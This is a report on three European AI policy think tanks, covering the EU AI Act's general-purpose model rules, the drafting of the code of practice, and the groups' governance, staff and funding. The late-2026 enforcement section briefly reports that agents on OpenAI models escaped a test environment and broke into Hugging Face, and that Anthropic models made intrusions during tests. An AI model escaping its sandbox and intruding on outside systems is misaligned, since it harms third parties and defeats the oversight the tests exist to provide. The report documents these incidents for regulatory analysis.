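# Centre for Future Generations, Pour Demain and Interface in European AI policy

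## The EU's rules for general-purpose AI and how outsiders can influence them

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), Pour Demain and Interface are three small policy groups that work on the European Union's rules for the most capable artificial intelligence models. CFG is based in Brussels. Pour Demain has Swiss roots and a presence in Brussels, and Interface is a Berlin organisation that was called Stiftung Neue Verantwortung until 2024. Much of their work concerns the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. A few brief articles of the Act cover general-purpose AI models, such as those that run ChatGPT. Most of the detail came later, in a code of practice that independent experts wrote with comments from nearly a thousand participants.

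All three groups are think tanks, which employ researchers to study policy questions and publish proposals they hope officials will adopt. Think tanks are mostly funded by foundations, governments or companies. A trade association, such as the Digital SME Alliance for Europe's smaller technology firms, represents its member companies. A campaign group, such as Corporate Europe Observatory, which opposes corporate lobbying in Brussels, starts from a cause and tries to build public pressure for it. These categories overlap, since think tanks also sign open letters and lobby ministers.

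### What the AI Act requires of model makers

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and built it around uses of AI, banning a few, putting heavy duties on "high-risk" ones and leaving most of the rest alone. A model that can draft a contract, write software and answer medical questions has no single use to classify. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) traces how legislators responded after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The European Parliament took account of such models in its June 2023 version. Several governments, including those of France and Germany, challenged Parliament's position that autumn, and negotiators reached a compromise on 8 December after a 36-hour session.

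Article 3(63) of the final text defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other products. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release. That exception has since become the main legal question in the first test of the rules.

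Article 53 of the Act sets duties for every maker, or "provider", of a general-purpose model. The provider must keep technical documentation and give it to regulators on request. It must also give companies that build products on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law, and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training. Providers of certain open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties.

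Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists among its examples cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation of people, incidents with chemical, biological or nuclear materials, harm to fundamental rights, and loss of human control over AI. Under Article 51, regulators presume that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations, the single additions and multiplications that a computer performs. The maker must notify the Commission when the model passes this threshold or when it knows that the model will, and may argue that the model should not be classified this way. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold,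 and it can change the threshold.

Computing power is attractive as a test mainly because it is easy to count, but it is a weak indicator of what a model can do. The non-profit Partnership on AI called the threshold an imprecise proxy for risk in *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* and asked for updates.

Article 55 requires the maker of a model in this class to evaluate it, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and intrusion. Only a few companies make such models.

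### Why the detail went into a code

Articles 53 and 55 do not specify how thorough an evaluation must be or how much risk reduction is enough. EU product-safety law often works this way. Legislators state the goal, European standardisation bodies write technical "harmonised standards", and a company that follows the standards is presumed to comply with the law. For the AI Act, the Commission asked two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, expected this to take up to three years, but the duties on general-purpose models were to apply from 2 August 2025. Article 56 therefore provides for codes of practice to fill the gap. Another argument for codes was flexibility, since the Commission can revise a code faster than Parliament and governments can amend a regulation.

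Signing the code is voluntary. In its call for participants, the European Commission (2024) explained that makers could rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until a suitable standard existed, or show compliance by other adequate means. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) points out that a company that refuses to sign still has to obey the Act.

The choice of a code also affected who could take part. In a brief for the European Policy Centre, Torchio and Goodger note that no EU legislation regulates how officials should draw up such codes. The Commission therefore had much discretion over whom to admit, who would write the code, and how long people had to comment. The brief thanks experts from Pour Demain and the Future of Life Institute for their contributions.

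### How the code was made

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models, ran the process. Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a law-firm blog, dates the Office's creation to a Commission decision of 24 January 2024. At the end of July 2024 the Office invited written views on the future code and called for people to help draft it. It received about 430 responses to the consultation. Those who wanted to help draft the code had until 25 August to sign up, and the Office checked their eligibility.

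The opening plenary took place online on 30 September 2024. The European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) puts attendance at nearly 1,000, among them model makers, companies that build on their models, academics and civil society organisations. Participants then chose one or more of four working groups. The AI Office had appointed independent experts to lead them:

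- Transparency and copyright, under the computer scientist Nuria Oliver and the law professor Alexander Peukert.
- Identifying and assessing systemic risk, under Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher in Vienna.
- Technical measures against systemic risk, under Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning.
- Risk management and governance inside the companies, under Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

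The chairs and their vice-chairs wrote the text. Participants could speak at the online meetings or send comments within two weeks, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The first draft came out on 14 November 2024, the groups discussed it from 18 to 21 November, and the chairs received 354 written submissions on it. A second draft followed on 19 December, with meetings in the week of 13 January. The third appeared on 11 March 2025, with comments due by 30 March. This draft contained two commitments for all makers, on transparency and copyright, and sixteen on safety and security for makers of models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

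The final code was due by 2 May 2025 but came out on 10 July. The Commission issued separate guidelines on the scope of the rules on 18 July. The Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member states' representatives, approved the code in the last days before the duties took effect on 2 August.

Torchio and Goodger trace how the list of systemic risks changed across the three drafts and the final text. The first draft had a single list of six. The second put some risks, including those to fundamental rights, in a lower tier of "additional risks for consideration", and critics objected that the Act contained no such ranking. The third renamed the lower tier, and the final text dropped the distinction. The chairs also removed whistleblower protections late in the process but kept a requirement for outside assessment of models, one of Interface's main subjects.

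Model makers had their own workshops with the chairs, the first on 23 October 2024, three weeks before anyone saw a draft. The Commission said this was because model makers were the code's main addressees, and the AI Office promised all participants high-level minutes. Corporate Europe Observatory called the arrangement privileged access. The chairs also planned workshops for civil society and downstream companies, but only in the last round. Torchio and Goodger report that working-group experts complained that the Commission had become markedly less open from about the third draft, when the largest concessions to industry happened.

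Chatham House records another complaint, that the pace and the technical knowledge required kept people out. This probably favoured small specialist groups, since two people who understand model evaluations could answer a long draft in two weeks, which a larger organisation without that expertise could not do. It is much harder to tell whose comments influenced the code. Partnership on AI contributed to all four working groups and claims that the final code reflects most of its recommendations. But a single draft drew 354 submissions, so many participants will have asked for the same things.

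### Where an outside group can act

Outsiders can first influence the rules while the law is being written. Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, amend the Commission's proposals, and a group can send suggested wording to either. During the 2023 negotiations, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, recommended that the term "general-purpose AI" also cover "foundation models" and "generative AI". Gstrein and colleagues report this recommendation and that the final Act uses the single category, but the match alone does not show that the recommendation caused the change.

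National ministries have influence beyond voting on laws. Their officials sit on the AI Board, which received progress reports during the drafting of the code and then assessed the result. A group with good contacts in one capital can therefore reach a Brussels process indirectly, which is most useful to groups outside Brussels.

Written consultations are the most open route and the most crowded. They continue long after a law passes, because the Commission keeps issuing guidelines and templates that determine what the articles mean in practice. Guidelines issued in July 2025, for instance, addressed who counts as the maker when one company modifies another's model. At the start of December 2026 two drafts were open for comment, though neither directly concerned general-purpose models. One was a template for assessing how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights, and the other explained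 new bans on certain AI-generated sexual content.

The Act also created standing bodies. On the Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts support the AI Office and national authorities. An Advisory Forum brings together commercial and non-commercial interests. At its second meeting, on 16 November 2026, members elected a co-chair from each side (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Outsiders have less formal access to enforcement. Anyone can use the AI Office's complaint tool against makers of the AI systems it supervises. Think tanks will seldom qualify for the two other channels, one for people who work with AI companies and one for businesses that build on general-purpose models. Otherwise, they can only make their case publicly. In July 2026 a group of organisations including the French non-profit SaferAI urged the Commission to use its new powers early. In November Pour Demain,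 The Future Society and CeSIA wrote to EU leaders asking for full enforcement, including fines and removal from the market where necessary.

### How things stand late in 2026

Before those powers began, the EU amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The regulation came from the "Digital Omnibus" on AI, which the Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify the rules. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for those inside regulated products. It banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026. It also clarified that the AI Office supervises AI systems whose maker also made the underlying model, with exceptions such as law enforcement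 and financial institutions. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) stresses that the general-purpose AI rules stayed in place.

The Commission has therefore been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, as originally scheduled. It can demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, order measures to reduce risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm. The AI Office prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues", which it had already held with makers during the preceding year.

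The Office is small for the job. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that it has 145 staff, including 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code. Meta has not, and Elon Musk's AI company accepted only the safety and security chapter.

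The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In July, agents running on two OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and Anthropic had disclosed intrusions by its own models during tests. On 6 November the Office sent both companies further questions about how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

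It is unsettled whether the Act covers these incidents. Some lawyers argue that it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* conceded that the rules do not apply during testing, but said they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The companies may well challenge that reading in court. In November, Virkkunen described investigations only as a possible next step after requests for information, although some October headlines had reported that one was under way. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reported in mid-October that the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty. The Commission was still gathering information in late November.

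## How the three groups began, who runs them and who works there

Interface is the oldest of the three groups and had worked on technology policy for several years before the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. CFG launched a month before that proposal, and Pour Demain was publishing papers on AI by 2022. AI is one of several programmes at Interface and CFG. Pour Demain works on AI and, separately, on biosecurity, and most of its AI work in Brussels concerns how officials apply the Act.

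### Interface

Interface was founded in 2008, after the financial crisis, as Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (roughly, "New Responsibility Foundation"). Its founders believed that government, business, universities and civil society had to work together on the large problems of the time.

According to Interface's *Tech analysis and policy ideas for Europe*, the organisation turned to technology and society in 2015 to fill a gap among German think tanks. In the notice about its change of name, Interface says it began building a technology think tank in 2014. The team may have started a year before the whole organisation changed course, but Interface does not explain the difference.

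Interface bases its case for independent experts partly on pay. It argues that public bodies lack specialists because technologists can earn ten times as much in the private sector as in government, and that companies and industry groups too often fill the gap. It gives no source for the tenfold figure. For each problem, its researchers bring together outside specialists from companies, charities, universities or the state and test draft proposals with them in workshops. Where nobody has collected the necessary data, Interface's own technologists do so, and it sometimes hires engineers to build the tools. The method suits a subject such as the testing of advanced AI models, since a few companies hold much of the knowledge.

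By 2024 the staff were working across Europe as well as on German policy, and the organisation wanted a name that foreigners could pronounce more easily. Its headquarters remain in Berlin, but it intends to recruit across the continent.

Interface is a registered association (*eingetragener Verein*), although its old name contained the German word for foundation. Under German law, an association's members normally elect its board. Interface's members share responsibility for how the organisation develops with its managing board, whose only member is the executive director, Anna Wohlfarth.

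The nine members are an unusual mixture for a technology think tank. Five are organisations:

- acatech, Germany's national academy of science and engineering
- the Union of the German Academies of Sciences
- the German Olympic Sports Confederation
- the recruitment firm Egon Zehnder
- the consultancy Deekeling Arndt Advisors

The other four are individuals. The list fits the founders' original aim of bringing different parts of society together better than the current programme. None of the organisations makes AI models.

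The ten advisers are closer to Interface's present work. They include Dietmar Harhoff of the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, Jeanette Hofmann of the WZB social science centre in Berlin, and Christina Lang of DigitalService, the German government's software unit. Klaus Landefeld comes from eco, the German internet industry's association, so at least one adviser represents companies with an interest in technology rules. Others, including Wolfgang Rohe of Stiftung Mercator and Ben Scott of Luminate, come from foundations.

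Interface has five programmes, which cover AI governance, cybersecurity, the regulation of online platforms, the global chip industry, and digital rights and government surveillance. In introducing itself, Interface presents its director, members and advisers but does not name its AI researchers, so their careers are harder to compare with those of Pour Demain's staff.

### The Centre for Future Generations

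Steven Schuurman, a technology entrepreneur, and Laurens de Groot, a social entrepreneur, launched the International Center for Future Generations (ICFG) in March 2021. It became operational in March 2022, when it recruited its first staff and opened an office in Rotterdam. It registered a Belgian association in May 2023 and opened its Brussels headquarters that September. These dates come from ICFG's *Our Governance Plan 2021-2025* (2023). The Centre for Future Generations' *Our mission* gives the same sequence by year and dates the founders' idea to 2021.

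ICFG's founders wrote in 2023 that people were living in an "Exponential Age" and that failing to help legislators deal with new technology could threaten democracy and even humanity. They required every activity to aim at an observable change in policy, such as a new or amended law, though they accepted that ICFG would often be one of many outside voices.

By November 2025 the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) had dropped "International" from its name. Its 2023 principles had warned that it might discover unknown "existential risks", but the same passage in its *Policy Plan 2026-2028* (2025) refers only to risks of emerging technologies. The new wording is probably easier for officials to accept, though CFG has not explained it. The plan still addresses extreme dangers, proposing an international institute to handle "potentially dangerous frontier AI research".

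#### Two legal bodies and one founder on both boards

CFG consists of a Dutch foundation (*stichting*) and a Belgian non-profit association (*vzw*). A Dutch foundation has no members who can vote out its leaders. CFG's board chooses and dismisses its own members. It must have an odd number of members, at least three, and each has an equal vote. The Belgian association employs staff and carries out activities in Brussels, and the foundation pays for it through donations.

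Schuurman chairs the foundation's board and represents the foundation on the association's board, where de Groot is the only other member. In both 2023 and 2025 the foundation's two other directors were Cressida Pollock, the secretary, and Professor Ian Goldin, the treasurer. The 2025 plan was to add de Groot and one more person, for a total of five directors.

De Groot had joined by July 2026, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Annual Report 2025* (2026). CFG had chosen a fifth director but had not yet announced the name. In 2023 it was looking for members of an advisory board, but the later plan does not include one, so CFG's formal structure has no equivalent of Interface's ten advisers.

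The foundation's board appoints the chief executive and oversees strategy. The chief executive runs the organisation and can make commitments of up to €50,000 alone. Two directors acting together can make larger commitments. The €50,000 limit is low for an organisation that spent more than €7 million in 2025.

#### A new chief executive and four programmes

Thomas Lingard became chief executive in March 2025. He came from the consumer goods company Unilever, where he was global head of sustainability. The staff he leads specialise in several unrelated technologies.

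In 2023 ICFG had five technology programmes, on advanced AI, neurotechnology, biotechnology, climate engineering and quantum technologies, with separate teams for foresight and governance. In Lingard's first year CFG moved the foresight and governance work into the technology programmes. Quantum technologies no longer appear among them. The four that remain are:

- Advanced AI
- Biotech, which covers both Europe's industry and protection against engineered diseases
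- Neurotech, which deals with devices that read or affect brain activity
- Climate Interventions, chiefly proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight

CFG also created an Incubator for short projects that fall outside these programmes. The first, "Tech & the Planet", examines how AI data centres affect Europe's electricity supply and climate goals.

CFG had the equivalent of 35 full-time staff in 2025. In July 2026 it said it wanted to stay that size while broadening its funding. Its management has changed quickly. Britte de Herdt took over finance and operations in March 2026, Velislava Petrova left the post of chief programme officer in May, and Lara Natale became chief impact officer in June. Of the four executives CFG listed in July, only the chief communications officer, Rowan Emslie, appears without a recent starting date. In January 2026 the staff moved to Norrsken House, a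 shared building in Brussels for people working on social problems.

### The creation of Arq

By 11 May 2026 the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) had announced, in *CFG's Advanced AI programme finds a new home*, that its board had decided to move the Advanced AI portfolio into a new independent foundation called Arq. Max Reddel, the programme's director, would lead Arq. The foundation would be financially and operationally separate from CFG, continue the existing work, and expand into studying how well institutions and societies can cope with the most advanced AI.

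CFG gave its success as the reason. It argued that preparing for AGI (artificial general intelligence, usually understood to mean AI that matches people at most intellectual work) had gone from a niche concern to a mainstream one in the EU's institutions, and that such a fast-moving field needed its own organisation. By its own account, CFG had built its AI team over the previous two years, and EU strategies had cited the team's research.

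The decision reversed the board's plans within about six months. The policy plan that the board approved on 4 November 2025 placed Advanced AI first among the programmes for 2026 and contained no proposal to separate it from CFG. Under the plan, the programme's work would revolve around a "CERN for AI", a large public research institution named after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

Money may have played a part, since CFG was spending more than its annual income and drawing on reserves. A separate foundation can raise its own grants, and CFG no longer has to pay for the portfolio. But CFG did not give finances as a reason, and the argument that AI needed a dedicated organisation is plausible on its own.

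Reddel was already setting the programme's strategy and overseeing its research from Brussels, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Max Reddel*. His subjects included cooperation between governments, the design of new institutions, the geopolitics of AI, and "compute governance", meaning rules about the chips and data centres that developers need to build AI.

It is less clear who went with him. The announcement names no other staff, board members or funders for Arq. In June 2026 the Centre for Future Generations' *Advancing trustworthy AI* still listed a team of eight: Reddel as director, Aaron Maniam as a senior fellow, and the analysts and researchers Alex Petropoulos, Bálint Pataki, Bengüsü Özcan, Daan Juijn, David Janků and Eva Behrens. CFG may have been slow to update its website, or the transfer may still have been under way.

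CFG published its annual report in July 2026, after announcing Arq, but the report does not mention the new foundation. It presents Advanced AI as one of CFG's four current programmes and features the "CERN for AI" proposal prominently among the achievements of 2025. A reader who saw only this report would conclude that the team and its portfolio were still at CFG.

CFG kept some AI work. In the announcement, it promised to continue working on AI alongside its other technologies. Its annual report describes the Enforcement Tracker, a project that does not depend on the "CERN for AI". The tracker collects evidence on how authorities enforce EU digital laws, including the AI Act, the data protection law GDPR, and the two main laws on online platforms and large technology companies. CFG also wants to examine how many decisions people should hand to AI systems, from welfare claims to military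 targeting, and who should supervise them. Its AI work also includes the Incubator's project on data centres.

CFG also wrote that its next task was to turn "agenda-setting into institutional reality". This could refer to the European research institution, which was at the centre of the portfolio that moved to Arq, so the two organisations may overlap for some time. Proposals from 2025, such as the "CERN for AI" blueprint, are easier to attribute, because CFG published them and its Advanced AI team produced them before the board created Arq.

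### Pour Demain

Pour Demain, whose name means "for tomorrow" in French, has published much less about its origins. Its job advertisements and the available staff biographies give no founders, founding date or legal form. Its autumn 2024 advertisement, *Advocate for safe Artificial Intelligence in the EU*, describes the group as an independent non-profit think tank. Under Swiss law a non-profit can be an association or a foundation, among other forms, and without knowing which Pour Demain is, an outsider cannot tell whether members or a board have the final say.

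Pour Demain existed by 2022. Weblaw's *David Marti*, a biography on the site of a Swiss legal publisher, lists a white paper on monitoring AI that Marti and Luca Schaufelberger wrote for the group that year. It also lists a 2023 Pour Demain study of AI in Switzerland's critical infrastructure by Tobias Häberli, Marti, Nicolas Zahn and Patrick Stadler. These credits do not show that any of them founded the group.

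These early papers concerned Swiss policy, and the group later described itself more broadly. RegHorizon's profile *David Marti* lists him as AI programme manager at Pour Demain, which it calls a Swiss think tank. The Weblaw biography lists him as AI policy lead and calls the group European, as Pour Demain itself did when it was recruiting for Brussels in autumn 2024. Switzerland is not in the EU, so a Swiss group has no home government in the Council and needs staff in Brussels to follow the AI Act closely.

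Its job advertisements are the best record of how the organisation grew. In autumn 2024 it had an EU AI policy lead and was looking for a co-lead or policy officer to start in January 2025, midway through the drafting of the code of practice. The work included the enforcement of the AI Act and its technical standards.

About a year later it advertised for someone to lead the whole AI programme, with a deadline in January 2026. According to the advert, *AI Safety Policy Programme Lead*, the new leader would manage four or five staff in Brussels and Switzerland, plus consultants, from an office in Brussels or Bern. Pour Demain also mentioned an executive lead and a head of its EU AI policy branch, without naming them. It described a flat organisation in which the person responsible for a piece of work makes about 90% of the decisions on it. Its agenda included an AI summit that Switzerland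 expects to host in 2027.

In August 2026 Pour Demain advertised for a managing director to expand "Pour Demain Europe" from five staff to more than ten. The five were probably much the same people as the AI team of the previous winter, since both groups were the same size and worked across Brussels and Switzerland. Pour Demain Europe was building its own leadership, and the new director would represent it to a separate Pour Demain board. It is unclear from the advertisement whether Pour Demain Europe is a separate legal entity or a branch with its own name.

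Growth was already straining the group's informal culture. In January it offered salaries within an "egalitarian pay structure". In August it was willing to match or exceed a new managing director's previous salary, even if that went beyond its usual policy. The director's tasks would include designing hiring and management systems that could preserve the flat structure with twice as many people.

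Pour Demain remains much smaller than CFG, which had 35 full-time equivalent staff in 2025. The difference is narrower on AI alone, where CFG's programme page listed eight people in 2026, compared with five at Pour Demain Europe. Pour Demain may also have biosecurity staff, who would not be counted in the five.

### The careers behind the AI work

Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain has the clearest documented link to the institutions that wrote the AI Act. Before joining the group, he worked on the Act in the secretariat of the European Parliament's Internal Market and Consumer Protection committee, one of the two committees that led Parliament's work on it. A committee's secretariat is made up of Parliament officials who organise its business and help its members with legislative texts. Farrell also worked in public affairs consultancy, dealing with companies on digital and financial technology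 policy, and studied economics and public policy at Erasmus University Rotterdam.

Sources differ on Jimmy Farrell's title at Pour Demain. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists him as EU AI policy lead in its profile *Jimmy Farrell*, while the Tech Policy Press page *Jimmy Farrell* lists him as co-lead. He is also listed in the OECD's expert group on AI incidents, a subject close to the AI Act's reporting duties.

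Farrell has seen Brussels lawmaking from inside Parliament and from industry, which helps Pour Demain when it comments on legal drafts. His experience is weak evidence of influence, though, because it is unclear from his biographies whether he handled the articles on general-purpose models, and his old committee did not write the code of practice.

Marti has a background in physics and data science. Before Pour Demain, he worked for the Swiss Federal Office for the Environment and a European renewable energy company. Between them, he and Farrell had experience of public administration in Switzerland and the EU.

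The job titles of CFG's eight-person AI team suggest a division between policy and research. Petropoulos, Pataki and Behrens had "policy" in their titles, Juijn's speciality was computational governance, and Özcan and Janků were listed as researchers. It is not clear from the titles whether CFG recruited the team from government, universities or AI companies.

Pour Demain's job advertisements give more detail about the people it wants, though not about those it hired. In 2024 it asked for experience in AI risk management and an interest in EU politics, ideally with a few years' experience in that field too. By 2026 it was asking for a professional background in AI governance or AI safety, the field concerned with preventing serious harm from advanced AI. Applicants for the post of *(Senior) Advisor, AI Safety* could choose between two tracks. People on the policy track would live in Brussels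 and meet officials, while those on the research track could live elsewhere and would ideally have tested AI models themselves.

The application forms also test how well people know the field by asking them to name two or three thinkers on AI who have influenced them. In August 2026 Pour Demain added a question about which organisations, other than itself, the applicant would fund with $1 million to strengthen AI governance. Such questions favour people already in the AI safety community. That helps a team of five that needs new staff to be useful quickly, but it probably also means that most of its recruits already share its view of which dangers matter most. Interface describes a broader search, in which its researchers look for relevant knowledge in companies, universities, charities and government.

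## Who pays for the three groups

CFG spent €7.28 million in 2025, about three times as much as Interface, which spent €2.36 million. Both depend mainly on grants from charitable foundations. Some grants pay for a particular piece of work, while others go to "core" costs such as rent, management and salaries, which leaves the think tank freer to choose its subjects. It is unclear how much Pour Demain spends or who funds it.

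### CFG's income and its shrinking reserve

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) reported spending of €7,282,136 and income of €5.58 million in 2025. It covered the gap of about €1.70 million, or 23% of spending, from reserves built up from earlier core grants, and described this as a planned way to grow before it had confirmed new income. Salaries, contractors and other staff costs came to €3.9 million, 53% of spending. Delivering the programmes cost another €1.5 million.

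CFG's Dutch foundation also publishes a yearly form that Dutch tax law requires of public-benefit charities, whose donors can deduct their gifts from tax. In the 2025 edition, the Centre for Future Generations' *Standard form publication requirement Fundraising institutions (ANBI)*, the totals are about €160,000 lower than in the annual report, probably because the form leaves out money that the Belgian association raised and spent itself. The loss is the same. With the 2023 figures, which the Centre for Future Generations published on the previous year's form, the accounts cover three years:

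| Year | Income | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | €2,660,000 | €1,962,502 | +€697,498 |
| 2024 | €3,730,060 | €4,796,626 | −€1,066,566 |
| 2025 | €5,416,507 | €7,121,698 | −€1,705,191 |

CFG's income doubled in two years, while its spending more than tripled. Its reserve for lean periods fell from €2.82 million at the end of 2024 to €464,976 a year later. This drop exceeds the 2025 loss by about €646,000, and CFG does not explain the difference on the form. Its cash fell from €5.07 million to €0.96 million.

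The remaining reserve would last a little over three weeks at the 2025 rate of spending, so CFG cannot repeat that year's deficit. It would need almost a third more income to keep spending at that rate. CFG says it is moving away from relying on reserves.

These figures make it more likely that money influenced the creation of Arq, but it is hard to say how much CFG saved as a result. CFG's annual report breaks down spending by type of cost, such as staff or project work, not by programme, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the €7.28 million went to AI.

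### CFG's donors

Two foundations, Dreamery and Tanka, provided the seed money for the Centre for Future Generations (CFG). According to CFG's *Funding principles*, their grants cover its baseline costs for the first five years. CFG launched in March 2021 and began operating a year later, so that period ends in 2026 or 2027, depending on which date it counts from. The Powoki Foundation also gives general support. Other donors pay for particular programmes, including the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds a project in the Climate Interventions programme.

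Dreamery's money is linked to Schuurman, CFG's co-founder and chair. CFG describes the seed grant as part of his long record of philanthropy in Europe. It also says Dreamery has supported youth-led campaign groups and pro-climate and pro-European political parties in the Netherlands, in Germany and at the European level.

CFG refuses money from political parties and from groups that exist to advance a party's interests. This rule does not bar money from a foundation that gives to parties. Politicians who oppose those parties may still see CFG as partisan, though CFG's own disclosure of the connection probably helps. CFG says it will deal with representatives from across the political spectrum, except those who encourage misogyny, discrimination or other extreme behaviour.

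The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) wrote in its policy plan for 2026 to 2028 that it would ultimately like no single donor to provide most of its annual income, but that this might take time. This suggests that one donor did provide most of it when the board approved the plan in November 2025, though CFG does not confirm this. CFG names its supporters but does not say how much each gave, so outsiders cannot check how far it is from the goal.

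CFG also refuses "primary" funding from governments and companies, but does not define "primary". The British agency's grant shows that CFG accepts some public money, and the same wording would allow it to take a smaller sum from a company.

#### A small grant with full accounts

The best-documented of CFG's AI grants, and one of the smallest, is a $30,000 award from ACX Grants, the grant programme of the blog Astral Codex Ten, which has many readers in the AI safety community. CFG's page on Manifund, a website where projects seek charitable funding, describes the award. The money supported *Advanced AI: Possible Futures*, a set of scenarios for European officials. CFG said that without the grant, the project would move much more slowly and CFG would have to choose between building a dashboard of economic indicators and meeting officials.

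After exchange and transfer costs, CFG received €25,613. It spent €25,034.62 of this on 85% of the salary cost of the analyst leading the work, from January to April 2026. The rest went on software, local transport, a train journey and a €21 working lunch. CFG overspent by €18.39 and covered this from its core funds.

The whole award is about 0.35% of CFG's 2025 spending. If CFG published even rough accounts like these for its large grants, readers could judge how much each donor matters to its AI work.

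CFG has another connection with the AI safety community. According to the same page, it developed the scenarios with input from experts at Forethought, Open Philanthropy, the AI Futures Project, Epoch AI and the RAND Corporation, which all study or fund work on advanced AI. Such advice can influence a report as much as a grant can, but it does not appear in financial accounts.

### Interface's donors

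Interface publishes far more about individual donors. Interface's *Financial Transparency* lists 27 funders for 2024, with the amount, the programme that each supported and any restriction on its use. The five largest were:

- The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, an American foundation, with €606,000 for cybersecurity policy and core costs.
- Luminate, with €350,000 for core costs.
- The German government's commissioner for culture and media, with €346,000 for work on online platforms.
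- Stiftung Mercator, a German foundation, with €305,000 for several programmes, including those on platforms and chips.
- Coefficient Giving, with €219,000.

Coefficient Giving, the American grant-maker formerly named Open Philanthropy, is one of the largest funders of AI safety work. The funder's grant supported Interface's Data Science Unit, programme on the global chip industry and core costs. Interface lists the grant as unrestricted. Only one grant on the 2024 list, €32,000 from the Carl Zeiss Stiftung, is assigned to AI governance. In the summary above the list, Interface also credits Mercator with supporting AI. Core grants could have paid for AI work too, including the work on independent testing of models, so the programme labels may understate donors' contribution to it.

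It is difficult to turn these amounts into shares of Interface's income because the totals differ. The listed grants and fees add up to about €2.73 million, but the same page gives Interface's 2024 income as €1,856,207. In the annual accounts, *Bilanz zum 31. Dezember 2025*, income for 2024 comes to about €2.33 million. Timing is the most likely reason, since foundations often pay in advance for several years, and an organisation may count a grant when it arrives or as it spends the money. At the end of 2024 Interface held €1.23 million in donations that it might have had to repay under certain conditions. Coefficient Giving provided about 8% of the listed total.

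#### A different picture in 2025

Interface also has to declare its finances in the German parliament's lobby register. According to the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), Interface received between €1.61 million and €1.62 million in gifts in 2025. Stiftung Mercator gave between €890,000 and €900,000, about 55% of the total. Mercator's money went to core costs, the Data Science Unit, and work on technology and geopolitics, the supervision of online platforms, and artificial intelligence.

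The Carl Zeiss Stiftung gave between €260,000 and €270,000, about 16% of the gifts, for a study of whether Germany and Europe have enough skilled people in AI. The German Foreign Office provided a similar amount, which is listed separately in the register as public funding. The ministry paid for two cybersecurity projects, one on how governments can put the United Nations' norms for cyberspace into national policy, especially to protect software supply chains, and one assessing Chinese cyber operations.

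Mercator therefore provided most of Interface's gifts in 2025 and roughly 38% of its total income. That total, about €2.37 million according to the accounts, includes public grants and fees.

The register is much less detailed than Interface's own list, because Interface has to name only donors who gave more than €10,000 and more than 10% of all gifts. The unnamed donors together gave between €440,000 and €470,000. Coefficient Giving may be among them, but if so it gave less than about €162,000. The same limit applies to Hewlett and Luminate, the two largest donors on the 2024 list, so either their support fell sharply or Interface recorded earlier, multi-year grants in 2024. The 2025 entry names none of the American foundations that supported Interface the year before.

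Interface's finances look steadier than CFG's. It finished 2025 with a surplus of €7,771 and equity of €874,885, and the equity would cover about four and a half months of spending. It had €2.27 million in the bank, but its liabilities included €1.29 million in donations that it might have to return. Staff costs were €1.73 million, or 73% of spending.

### Pour Demain's missing accounts

Pour Demain's budget and donors are hard to find, and it is unclear whether the group publishes them. They may appear in the EU Transparency Register, if Pour Demain has an entry. The register is meant to show the public which interests are trying to influence EU decisions and how much money they use, including donations and sponsorship.

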